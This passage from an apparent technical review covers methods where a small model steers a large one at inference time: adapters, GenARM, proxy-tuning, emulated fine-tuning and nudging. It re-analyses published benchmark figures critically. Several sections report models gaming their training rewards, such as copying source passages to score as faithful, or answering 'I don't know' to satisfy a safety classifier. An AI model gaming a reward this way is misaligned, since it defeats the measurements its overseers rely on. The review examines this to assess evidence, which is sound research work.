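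An adapter trained only with GPT-2 cut GPT-3's average maximum toxicity by almost half, with no loss of fluency. Presumably the correction carries over because insults are similar whichever model writes them. Training the adapter with the distilled stand-in for GPT-3 reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity somewhat.

The adapter could also be very small. Lu and colleagues tried adapters of five sizes on GPT-3, from a distilled version of GPT-2 up to GPT-2 XL. Even the smallest, about a thousandth of GPT-3's size by their estimate, came close to the main result. Avoiding offensive words may not take much capacity, so the finding may not extend to harder behaviours.

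Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so an adapter could learn to score well without writing less offensive text. As a check, human raters compared outputs on 100 prompts. They judged text from the distilled-stand-in adapter less toxic than plain GPT-3's in 18 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 5 percent. For the reused adapter, the figures were 17 and 9 percent. The raters saw no difference in most comparisons, which is unsurprising because GPT-3 produced a toxic continuation for only a fifth of prompts even with 25 attempts. The ratings support the finding that both adapters reduce toxicity, but the reused adapter's margin is small.

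### Keywords in order

The next task was to write a sentence containing given keywords in a given order. GPT-3 was surprisingly bad at this, even with explicit instructions.

| Model | All keywords in order (%) | Fluency (automatic) | Overall human rating (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 37.0 | 94.9 | 2.60 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 72.9 | 74.0 | 2.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 2.90 |
| GPT-4 | 84.8 | 95.5 | 2.96 |
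| GPT-3 with adapter | 88.5 | 92.6 | 2.88 |

Ten worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's coverage to only 45.7 percent. Plain GPT-2 could not do the task at all, so the adapter needed the distilled stand-in.

This is the most convincing of the five results. The reward multiplied coverage by a fluency score, so coverage was again both the reward and the test. The overlap does little harm here because coverage is measured by checking whether a sentence contains the words in the right order, not by a classifier whose errors the model could exploit. The model could still meet that rule with awkward sentences. When Lu and colleagues rewarded coverage alone, it rose to 90.8 percent and fluency fell to 83.9. When they rewarded both, human raters put the adapted GPT-3 well above plain GPT-3 and slightly below GPT-4.

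The method also worked on LLaMA-13B, a base model. A 7-billion-parameter adapter raised its coverage from 28.7 to 81.5 percent without changing its fluency.

The adapter got better results than fine-tuning GPT-3, but it probably wasn't cheaper. The paper says it cost a fraction of the $156.82 spent on fine-tuning. The GPT-3 outputs for training the stand-in cost only $28.59, but that excludes the computation for training the stand-in and the adapter. All the training in the paper took about 3,000 GPU hours. If this task accounted for a fifth of that, the computation would have added $300 even at 50 cents an hour.

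### When the reward is also the test

The other three tasks depend more heavily on automatic judges, and the same judges usually supplied the reward.

For open-ended writing, the models continued news articles from their first 32 words. The reward multiplied scores for diversity, coherence and "human-likeness", which was the probability, according to an OpenAI detector, that a human wrote the text. All three were also test metrics, but the paper reports one measure outside the reward, Mauve, which compares a whole set of machine-written texts with a set of human ones. On GPT-2 XL, Mauve rose from 63.9 with the best ordinary decoding method to 84.2 with the adapter. On GPT-3, it rose from 63.7 to 71.4 with a reused adapter and 73.2 with a distilled stand-in. Human raters also preferred the adapter's text 1.8 times as often as the alternatives, so the improvement was not limited to the detector's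 scores.

The results on dialogue safety give more reason for caution. A 1-billion-parameter adapter steered BlenderBot, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot, as it replied to potentially unsafe messages. The adapter's reward included a safety classifier that Lu and colleagues had trained themselves. On that classifier, the adapter raised BlenderBot's safety score from 0.53 to 0.78, above ChatGPT's 0.74. Human raters instead scored ChatGPT slightly higher for safety, at 1.60, compared with 1.57 for the adapted BlenderBot and 1.43 for plain BlenderBot. The adapter made BlenderBot safer on both measures, but BlenderBot beat ChatGPT only on the one used in training. The raters also found the adapted BlenderBot's replies more coherent than ChatGPT's, which were often stock refusals.

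The last task was to answer from a given passage without inventing anything. A classifier judged 10.3 percent of plain BlenderBot's responses faithful to the passage, compared with 76.6 percent with the adapter and 58.6 percent for the best model trained directly on the task. With the adapter, word overlap with the passage also rose from 9.8 to 80.1. This makes the gain in faithfulness less impressive, because the easiest way to be faithful to a passage is to repeat it. When the reward was faithfulness alone, the faithfulness score reached 85.3 and many responses were exact copies. Adding coherence and engagingness to the reward made the responses more natural, but the overlap of 80.1 suggests that they still copied a good deal.

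The safety adapter behaved similarly under a safety-only reward, reaching 0.85 on the classifier with replies such as "I don't know". The reward limits how good an adapter can be, and each new goal needs a computable reward and new training.

These results are all for models from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4's 84.8 percent on keywords is the 2023 version's score, so we can't use it to predict how much an adapter would add to a current model.

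### Training from examples instead of rewards

Later work kept the product of two models and replaced the reinforcement learning, which was the most awkward part. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train the small model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Writing R for the small model's probability of a whole answer, training minimises:

−log σ(b · [log R(preferred) − log R(rejected)])

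The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Training involves no large model and no sampling. During generation, the method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by R's probability raised to the power 1/β.

GenARM treats log R as the reward. In principle, this lets a small language model express any preference that an ordinary reward model can, even though the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one and rewards need not. Any reward r can be turned into a suitable R by taking exp(r) for each answer and dividing by the total for that prompt. Log R then differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The proof is about whole answers, so working one token at a time still involves an approximation.

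At equal sizes, GenARM matched direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains a model's own weights on preference pairs. GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model with GenARM in 48 percent of 300 comparisons and the DPO-trained model in 45 percent. A single 7-billion-parameter guide nearly matched DPO when steering a 13-billion-parameter model, and with a 70-billion-parameter model it recovered more than 70 percent of the gain from training the large model directly. The large models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the guide only had to add the part of alignment that comes from preferences.

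A user can also combine several guides, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and change their weights without retraining. But running several guides takes more computation, and their corrections can conflict. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one guide for all the preferences. The desired weights are an input that scales and shifts the guide's internal features. When a smaller guide steered a larger frozen model, this method improved a standard measure of the range of available trade-offs by 9.1 percent on a safety task and 5.4 percent on an assistant task.

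Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, apply the same training to models that answer questions about images. Their method, TITA, needs no human labels. The large model's answer to a question about the original image serves as the rejected answer. The model then answers the same question about several altered copies of the image and merges these answers into a fuller one, which serves as the preferred answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter guide learns from these pairs.

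With the guide, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 48.8 to 20.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 41.3 to 12.5 percent for DeepSeek-VL2, which has 27.5 billion parameters. The best direct training method reached 20.5 percent on LLaVA, so the guide did about as well with 0.4 hours of training instead of 7.5. These tests are also separate from the training signal, so they are stronger evidence than most of the adapter scores from 2023. Too much guidance does harm here as well. On a general test of visual ability, LLaVA's score peaked when the guide's probabilities were raised to the power 0.6, and fell at higher powers.

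The Residual Alignment Model, from *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025), uses the plain product again but can learn from ordinary example answers. To teach the small model the difference between example answers and the large model's own, training raises its probability for each example answer and lowers it, with a much smaller weight, for an answer that the large model wrote to the same prompt. The table shows length-corrected win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4. The small model had 1 billion parameters for Llama and 3 billion for Qwen.

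| Large model and task | Large model alone | With small aligner | Large model fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructions | 12.5 | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 65.7 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, summaries | 59.8 | 61.9 | 66.9 |

The paper's main figure for instructions is a 20 percent improvement in win rate, but this is relative to a low starting point. The aligner closed around 60 percent of the gap to direct fine-tuning on instructions. On summaries, it closed the whole gap for Llama but only 30 percent for Qwen. The large models also had a short round of fine-tuning first, on a few thousand examples, so that they would end their answers properly.

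On a separate set of preference data, larger aligners helped only slightly, as in the adapter-size test on GPT-3. Results on these data also barely changed as the weight on the rejected answers, which take the place of the large model's answers, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. At the low end, that term has almost no effect, so the aligner is close to an ordinary fine-tuned small model. Multiplying the two models' probabilities may therefore work reasonably well even if the small model doesn't learn a true correction.

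### Does it help to train with the large model?

The original reason for a policy adapter was to train on the combined output, but GenARM and TITA train the guide without the large model's probabilities. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested what training on the combined output adds, using the logit difference instead of the product. Their method, Consistent Proxy Tuning (CPT), differs from ordinary proxy-tuning by computing the combined logits during training as well as generation. It measures the error on those logits and updates only the small model.

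When Llama-2-7B steered Llama-2-13B, average accuracy on six language tasks was 70.6 percent with proxy-tuning and 73.0 percent with CPT, which trains the two models together. Fine-tuning the 13B model directly gave 76.5 percent. The fine-tuned 7B model alone also scored 70.6 percent, so on these tasks adding the larger model gained nothing on average with ordinary proxy-tuning and 2.4 points with CPT.

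CPT's drawback is that it queries the large model for every training example. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, replace most of these queries with a stand-in that takes less compute, much as Lu and colleagues did for GPT-3. They query the large model for its logits on a varied sample of roughly 1 percent of the training data, then fit a Gaussian process to the results. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts values for new inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. During training, the small model uses the predicted logits, and the method queries the large model only where the uncertainty is high.

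The table gives average accuracy over 11 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

| | Llama-2, 7B and 13B | Mistral, 7B v0.1 and v0.2 | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B and 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, untuned | 55.9 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 79.3 |
| Small model alone, fully fine-tuned | 85.3 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Proxy-tuning | 84.9 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| CPT | 86.4 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
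| Gaussian-process stand-in | 86.9 | 87.2 | 92.1 | 92.5 |
| Target model, fully fine-tuned | 88.6 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 94.1 |

The stand-in matched CPT with less than 2 percent as many queries, and both clearly beat proxy-tuning. The paper emphasises the rise from 55.9 to 86.9 percent for Llama-2-13B, but most of that gain comes from the small model, which reaches 85.3 percent alone. Adding the larger model raised the score by one to two points for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. For Mistral, where the two models are the same size, the combination did slightly worse than the fine-tuned small model alone.

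The stand-in's task was also easier here than it would be in free writing, because each task has only a few possible answers, so the Gaussian process has to predict only a few logits. On one task with two possible answers, Xie and colleagues cut the number of queries from 8,551 to two, and accuracy stayed about the same. The small model can have learned almost nothing specific about the large one from two queries, so there was probably not much to learn on a task like that.

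## How much does a small aligned model transfer without further training?

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning skip the joint training that Consistent Proxy Tuning adds, so they can use a small model that is already aligned, often a publicly available one. Mitchell and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning to study which abilities come from pretraining and which from alignment. Liu and colleagues wanted proxy-tuning to substitute for aligning the large model, so they tested it on standard benchmarks.

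### Facts from pretraining, helpfulness from alignment

Mitchell and colleagues used three families of models.

| Family | Base models | Aligned models | Alignment training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 7B and 65B | Vicuna 7B and 33B | Imitating conversations that users had with ChatGPT |
| Llama-2 | 7B and 70B | Chat 7B and 70B | Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF |
| Falcon | 7B and 180B | Instruct 7B and chat 180B | Imitating conversations between people and chatbots |

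The comparison in each family covered the small aligned model, the large aligned model and two combinations. "Up-scaling", the practical use of the method, adds the small pair's logit difference to the large base model. "Down-scaling" adds the large pair's difference to the small base model. Down-scaling saves nothing, since anyone who has the large aligned model could run it directly, but it isolates the effect of doing only the alignment at a larger scale.

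The models answered 256 prompts from each of two datasets. One was Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, with everyday requests for things like film recommendations and home repairs. The other was ELI5, questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, often of science or politics. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and scored its helpfulness by estimating the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied. The researchers then rescaled both measures so that the small aligned model scores 0 and the large aligned model scores 1.

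Averaged over the families and datasets, up-scaling achieved nearly 70 percent of the improvement in factuality. It also improved helpfulness, but by less. Down-scaling, by contrast, mostly improved helpfulness. This supports the idea that facts come largely from pretraining and that alignment teaches the model to use them for the reader. It also means that a small aligned model doesn't transfer everything, because some of the helpfulness comes only from aligning a larger model.

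There was no 65-billion-parameter Vicuna, so for Llama-1 a score of 1 stands for a 33-billion-parameter aligned model. The up-scaled combination uses a base model about twice that size. The Llama-1 results therefore don't measure how close up-scaling comes to aligning the 65-billion-parameter model.

GPT-4 supplied all these scores, so Mitchell and colleagues checked its fact-checking against human raters. They asked GPT-4 and the raters whether each of 100 answers by Falcon-40B-Instruct to ELI5 questions contained any factual error. GPT-4 and the raters agreed on 61 percent of the answers, which is not much better than chance because the researchers had chosen a model that made errors in about half its answers. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

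GPT-4 was probably better at judging these answers than paid raters with limited time. But if it was wrong in 23 percent of the disagreements, it misjudged at least 9 of the 100 answers, and more if both judges made the same mistake on others. That accuracy is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of prompts. The check did not cover the helpfulness scores, where GPT-4's preferences matter more.

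### A dial between helpfulness and harmlessness

Some requests pit helpfulness against harmlessness. The paper's example is a user who asks how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Ordinary alignment fixes the trade-off during training, but the logit difference makes it adjustable. Mitchell and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models with DPO, one only on preferences about helpfulness and the other only on preferences about harmlessness. They then blended the two implied rewards:

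λ · log(A_helpful / S) + (1 − λ) · log(A_harmless / S)

At λ = 1 the model is purely helpful, and at λ = 0 it is purely harmless. As λ changed, GPT-4's helpfulness scores and the share of harmful answers moved smoothly together. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one gave more helpful answers for the same share of harmful ones across the whole trade-off. This is a good reason to prefer logit arithmetic to a fixed model, although a user has to train or find two specialised small models first.

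### Proxy-tuning on standard benchmarks

Liu and colleagues steered the 13B and 70B base versions of Llama-2 with the 7B chat model and its 7B base version. They used four benchmarks:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, and the score is the share of comparisons won.
- GSM consists of arithmetic word problems.
- ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group of people, and the model should decline to add another. A classifier measured how often the reply was toxic.
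- TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, has 817 questions, which the models answered both as multiple choice and in their own words. In the open version, an answer had to be both true and informative.

In one GSM problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The 13B base model answered only "$16". With steering, it subtracted three and then four to get nine eggs, and reached the correct answer of $18.

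The paper's main result is that proxy-tuning closed 88 percent of the gap between the 70B base model and the directly aligned 70B model. The last two columns below show this share, recomputed from the published scores, for the steered model and for the 7B chat model on its own.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B chat | Gap closed by steering (%) | Gap closed by 7B chat alone (%) |
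|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins (%) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97 | 91 |
| GSM, correct (%) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53 | 32 |
| ToxiGen, toxic (%) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65 | 52 |
| TruthfulQA, open (%) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121 | 107 |
| Average | | | | | 87 | 76 |

The recomputed average is about 87 percent, slightly below the published 88.1, but results varied widely by task. Steering recovered almost everything on open-ended instructions and toxicity, about two thirds on multiple choice, and only about half on arithmetic. The 121 percent on open TruthfulQA also raises the average, which would be 83 percent if that result were counted as 100.

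As the last column shows, the 7B chat model alone closes 76 percent of the gap, because most of the gap is the difference between a model that answers questions and one that often doesn't. Someone with a large base model and a small chat model would otherwise just use the small one, so it is the right baseline for steering. Steering added 5.5 points over that baseline on AlpacaFarm, 9 on GSM, 3 to 4 on TruthfulQA, and nothing on ToxiGen. These gains are real but much smaller than the headline 88 percent suggests.

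Mitchell and colleagues found that steering closed 70 percent of the gap between the small and large aligned models on AlpacaFarm, 31 percent on GSM and 27 percent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. This measure doesn't work for ToxiGen, where both aligned models had a perfect score, or for open TruthfulQA, where the large one did worse than the small one.

At 13B, the published figure for the overall gap closed is 91 percent. On arithmetic, steering closed about 77 percent of the gap at 13B and 53 percent at 70B, but the steered 70B model still solved more problems, at 32.0 percent compared with 26.4 percent for the steered 13B model. The same small pair closes a smaller share of the gap at 70B because the 70B chat model is much better at arithmetic than the 13B one.

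The test setup probably understated the base models' ability. The prompts contained no worked examples, because the chat models struggled to follow the format of such examples. On GSM, models could write up to 512 tokens and the scoring took the last number in a reply as the answer, so it would have marked a base model wrong for solving the problem and then starting a new one. A higher base score would make the share of the gap closed on arithmetic even smaller.

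The prompts also differed, as only the chat model in the combination read the question in its chat format, while the two base models did not. On TruthfulQA, the chat model also had a system prompt, a standing instruction to be honest and not to share false information. The logit difference therefore includes the effect of that instruction as well as alignment training. This is a reasonable way to use the method, but training alone may not account for the gain over the base model.

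### Can steering preserve knowledge that alignment damages?

On open TruthfulQA, 92.3 percent of the steered 70B model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8 percent for the 70B chat model. Slightly fewer of the steered model's answers were informative, 92.8 percent compared with 93.8 percent. Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge better than changing the weights, since direct alignment sometimes harms performance on tests of knowledge.

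This is plausible, but the 7B chat model alone also beat the 70B chat model on the combined score. Some of the steered model's advantage may therefore come from the small model's response style, such as disputing a misleading question. On the multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow such responses, the 70B chat model scored 9 points higher than the steered one.

### Which words change

Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model's most likely token at each step of a reply with the steered model's. Steering changed the most likely token 17.3 percent of the time on AlpacaFarm, 13.5 percent on GSM, 18.0 percent on open TruthfulQA and 24.6 percent on ToxiGen. The changes were most common near the start of a reply. But steering only the first few tokens had limited success, because the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition once steering stopped.

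On TruthfulQA, steering most increased the probability of words typical of a careful assistant, in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In the equations within GSM solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left of the equals sign, which sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, which gives the result. The researchers conclude that steering contributes more to setting out the reasoning than to stating facts. Part of this difference could arise because only one continuation is correct after "16 − 3 =", and the base model may already give it a probability close to 1, leaving little room for steering to increase it.

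Mitchell and colleagues also compared the combined model with the small aligned model. The two gave similar probabilities for most tokens and very different ones for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the differences was in the number of calories. The combined model therefore differs from the large base model mainly in manner, and from the small aligned model in some of its facts. This fits the aim of taking facts from the large model and manner from the small one, though the cauliflower answer is only one example.

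### Code, where the small model did better alone

The division works less well when the small model has learned a subject as well as a style. Liu and colleagues tested this with CodeLlama-7B-Python, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B further on code in general and then on Python. The original Llama-2-7B served as the small base model. They used CodexEval, a set of 164 problems that each require a short Python function, and 200 problems from DS-1000, a set of data-science problems taken from Stack Overflow. The scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts passes the tests.

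| Model | CodexEval (%) | DS-1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B base | 33.7 | 26.2 |
| 13B steered | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 13B code model | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| 70B base | 62.0 | 43.9 |
| 70B steered | 70.7 | 50.6 |
| 70B code model | 89.2 | 67.6 |

At 13B, steering nearly doubled the base model's score on CodexEval, but the combination still did worse than the 7B code model alone on both tests. The difference on CodexEval is about five problems and could be chance. The difference on DS-1000 is almost 11 points, which is less likely to be chance. At 70B, the combination did slightly better than the 7B code model on CodexEval but still worse on DS-1000. It closed less than a third of the gap to the 70B code model on either test.

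In the regrouped formula, the combination is the small code model plus the difference between the large and small base models. Adding that difference didn't help, so Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help a model that has already specialised in a subject.

That seems roughly right, but the 13B and 70B code models are much better than the 7B one, so size does help with code when the large model itself is trained on it. The attempt to get the same benefit from large models without that training failed. Another cause may be that one badly chosen token can break a program, while a chat reply with an odd word is still usable. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

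### Training the small model for one task

Liu and colleagues got better results when they trained the small model on a single task. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on about 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and another on 7,500 arithmetic problems from GSM, then used each to steer the larger base models.

| Model | TriviaQA (%) | GSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B task model alone | 55.8 | 40.6 |
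| 13B steered | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| 13B fine-tuned directly | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 70B steered | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| 70B fine-tuned directly | 63.1 | 67.9 |

On trivia, steering the 13B model gained almost nothing over the small model alone, but steering the 70B model nearly matched direct fine-tuning. This would be expected if the large model supplies the facts, since the 70B model stores many more of them. On arithmetic, the steered 70B model beat the small one by 13 points and closed 76 percent of the gap, compared with 53 percent when the general chat model steered it. Arithmetic can therefore transfer fairly well if the small model has been trained on it, although fine-tuning the 70B model directly still scored 14 points higher.

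### Updating GPT-3.5

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, whose weights were private. Its training data reportedly ended in September 2021, so they tried to update it with RealtimeQA, a set of 3,531 multiple-choice questions about the news from June 2022 to December 2023. OpenAI provided only five log probabilities, but this mattered little because the method needed only those of the four answer letters. The researchers adjusted whichever letters appeared among the five and dropped the 1.8 percent of questions where none did.

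Further training on news articles raised the accuracy of the small model, Llama-2-7B, from 28.4 to 37.2 percent. Adding the difference between the trained and original Llama models' logits to those of GPT-3.5 raised its accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. The gain is small but statistically significant, and both Llama models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

The test was generous, however, because the training articles came from searching Google for each test question and keeping ten results. The resulting expert is called an "oracle" for this reason. In practice, nobody would know the questions in advance, so an expert trained on a general sample of recent news would probably help less. The experiment also concerns new facts rather than alignment, since OpenAI had already aligned GPT-3.5.

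### Changing the strength at every token

The strength α was 1 in all these experiments. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that no fixed value can suit every task, or even every token within one answer. When answering a maths question, the large model may need a lot of help from a small maths model to set up the calculation but very little to state a fact.

Their method picks a new α at each step. With L, S and A again standing for the three models' next-token predictions, and C for the combined prediction at a given α, it looks for the α that minimises:

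[KL(C ‖ L) − KL(A ‖ S)]² + [KL(L ‖ C) − KL(S ‖ A)]²

Steering should move the large model as far as fine-tuning moved the small one. The formula measures the distance in both directions because KL divergence depends on the direction. Without any training, the method tries up to 20 values, generally between 0 and 2, and keeps the best.

In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the rule gives α = 1, because that value moves the large model by the same distance as the small one. But suppose the large model already tended to answer the question, with probabilities of 0.10 for "1955", 0.81 for "Paris" and 0.09 for "Beijing". Fine-tuning moved the small model by a KL divergence of 0.73, but steering at α = 1 would move the large model by only 0.09, because there is little to correct. The rule would therefore raise α to 2, and even then the distance would be only 0.10. The rule assumes that both models should move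 by the same distance, which makes least sense when the large model needs little correction.

It still worked well in practice. Fan and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, news summaries and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They used a small model trained for each task, except on TruthfulQA, where they used a chat model. The table shows the average of the five scores.

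| | Steering with 1.1B | Steering with 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tuned model alone | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| 13B base | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Proxy-tuning, α = 1 | 30.0 | 44.4 |
| Adaptive strength | 34.4 | 46.1 |
| 13B fine-tuned directly | 47.8 | 47.8 |

Two of these averages, 30.0 and 34.4, are calculated from the individual scores because the paper's own averages, 31.7 and 34.9, don't match those scores. Adaptive strength beat proxy-tuning with both small models whichever averages are used, and it scored higher on all five tasks. It also did better than fixed strengths of 0.5 and 1.5.

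The paper reports that steering with the 7B model closed 96.4 percent of the gap, but that figure is the combined score divided by the score of the directly fine-tuned model. By that measure, an unsteered 13B model would already get 63 percent. Measured from the base model, as Liu and colleagues do, steering with adaptive strength closed about 90 percent of the gap and proxy-tuning closed 81 percent. The two measures differ much more for the 1.1B model, where the paper's 72.9 percent becomes about 25 percent and proxy-tuning closed almost none of the gap. With a guide this weak, even adaptive steering left the 13B model below its unsteered scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU.

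The method can also use several small models. Fan and colleagues paired the 13B model with four 7B experts, for arithmetic, truthfulness, trivia and summaries, without specifying the task. They used only one expert at each token because searching over every combination of strengths would take too long. On an abstract algebra question from MMLU, a subject none of the experts had been trained on, the arithmetic expert had the most influence, especially at the start.

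The equally weighted average of the familiar-task score and the MMLU score rose modestly, from 37.9 to 39.4, compared with 45.7 for a 13B model trained on all four tasks together. Arithmetic improved from 6.9 to 34.9 percent, but trivia fell from 36.5 to 22.5 and TruthfulQA from 46.1 to 42.3. The paper attributes the shortfall to conflicts between tasks. The trivia result suggests that the method often picked the wrong expert, since the right one scored 52.1 percent on trivia by itself. Adaptive strength is a clear improvement when the user knows the task and has a suitable small model, but it isn't yet a reliable way to choose among several small models.

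### Later tests on newer models

Proxy-tuning has since become a standard baseline, and newer results are mixed. In the averages given earlier from Xie and colleagues, the proxy-tuned large model scored below the fine-tuned small model in all four model families.

For Qwen3, steering even lowered the 14B model's average slightly. It helped on some tasks, raising accuracy at spotting duplicate questions from 77.9 to 84.8 percent, but sharply lowered accuracy on others. The untuned 14B model and the fine-tuned 8B model both scored about 85 percent at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, yet the combination scored 69.3. On a test of cause and effect, the two models scored 96.4 and 97.4 percent, and the combination scored 86.2. The separate models' errors can't explain losses this large, so the cause must be how their logits combine.

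These tests differ from the original use in two ways. The large Mistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had already been trained beyond pretraining, so they were not base models in need of alignment. The small models had trained on up to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task and were close to the best possible scores, so, as with code, a larger model had little to add.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) got a better result in a test closer to the original purpose. It steered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, from before and after instruction training. The Llama and OLMo families have different vocabularies, so the method combines their predictions for the next byte of text instead of the next token. The steered model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small OLMo model. Much as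 in Liu and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2, the small model had learned to follow instructions in general, and the large one had eight times as many parameters and no such training.

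## How does nudging decide when the small model should speak?

In nudging, the large base model generates the reply by itself until it gives no next token a high probability, and then the small aligned model supplies a word. Most tokens still come from the large model. Proxy-tuning instead adjusts the large model's scores at every token, although in Liu and colleagues' tests this changed the most likely token only 13 to 25 percent of the time.

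### Where alignment changes a reply

Nudging builds on a measurement by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At each position in a reply, they gave the base version of the same model the question and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. They called a position "unshifted" if the base model ranked that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

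With Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 percent were marginal and 7.8 percent were shifted. The shifted share is slightly above the 5 to 7 percent the paper gives for the three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models it compared. Most of the shifted tokens set the tone or layout of a reply, such as "Thank" at the start, "Here" before a list, or "However" and "cannot" in warnings and refusals. In one reply about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's weight and length were mostly at unshifted positions. Shifts became rarer as a reply went on.

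Lin and colleagues take this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the view that alignment mainly teaches a model which style to use with people, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. But at every position, the base model was given the aligned model's reply up to that point. After "Yo-Yo Ma was born in the city of", a base model needs no alignment to continue with "Paris". The 77.7 percent figure is therefore evidence that a base model can continue an aligned reply, which is easier than writing one. This is still encouraging for steering, because a few well-placed words may be enough to get the base model to continue in an aligned way.

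The share of shifted tokens also depends on the kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the measurement on reasoning and mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning shifted 5.5 percent of positions and left 78.9 percent unshifted, much as in 2023. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, shifted only 0.2 percent and left 95.1 percent unshifted.

### Finding those places without the large aligned model

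Lin and colleagues' measurement requires the aligned version of the large model, which steering is meant to replace. Fei and colleagues therefore needed a way to find the shifted positions from the base model alone, and another source for the words to put there. They tested both on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using 200 questions each from the GSM arithmetic problems, the MMLU exam and Lin and colleagues' open-ended instructions.

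The base model's uncertainty was a good guide to where its output would differ from the aligned model's. When Llama-2-70b gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1 on arithmetic problems, its chat version's top token was different more than 90 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.5 caught over 80 percent of the positions where the two models differed, while flagging only 11 percent of all tokens.

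About half of those flags are probably false alarms. If 7 percent of positions are shifted, 80 percent of them is 5.6 percent of all tokens, but 11 percent are flagged. A false alarm does little harm if the base model is choosing between two equally good phrases. It matters more if the base model is unsure of a fact, because the small model then supplies the fact.

Fei and colleagues tested whether a small aligned model could choose words in place of a large aligned one. The table shows how often, at shifted positions, the large model's first choice was among the small model's top three.

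| Aligned models | Arithmetic (%) | MMLU (%) | Open instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7B and 70B | 82.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 27B | 87.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0 | 42.7 | 46.9 |

This test is lenient, since nudging uses only the small model's first choice. But the small model doesn't have to match the large one exactly, because a reply can start with "Great" just as well as with "Sure".

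Later work supports using uncertainty to decide where to intervene. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Entropy was the most reliable signal for every alignment goal tested, while intervening based on position in the reply worked only partly. That method adjusts the base model's probabilities with a separate scoring model, so its results don't show whether a small aligned model supplies good words.

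### The procedure

Fei and colleagues presented the finished method at ACL, a major conference on language processing, in July 2025. With γ for the uncertainty threshold, it works as follows:

1. Both models read the prompt, the small one in its usual chat format.
2. The large base model computes its probabilities for the next token. If the highest is at least γ, that token joins the reply and this step repeats.
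3. If the highest is below γ, the small aligned model reads the reply so far and drafts up to 16 tokens.
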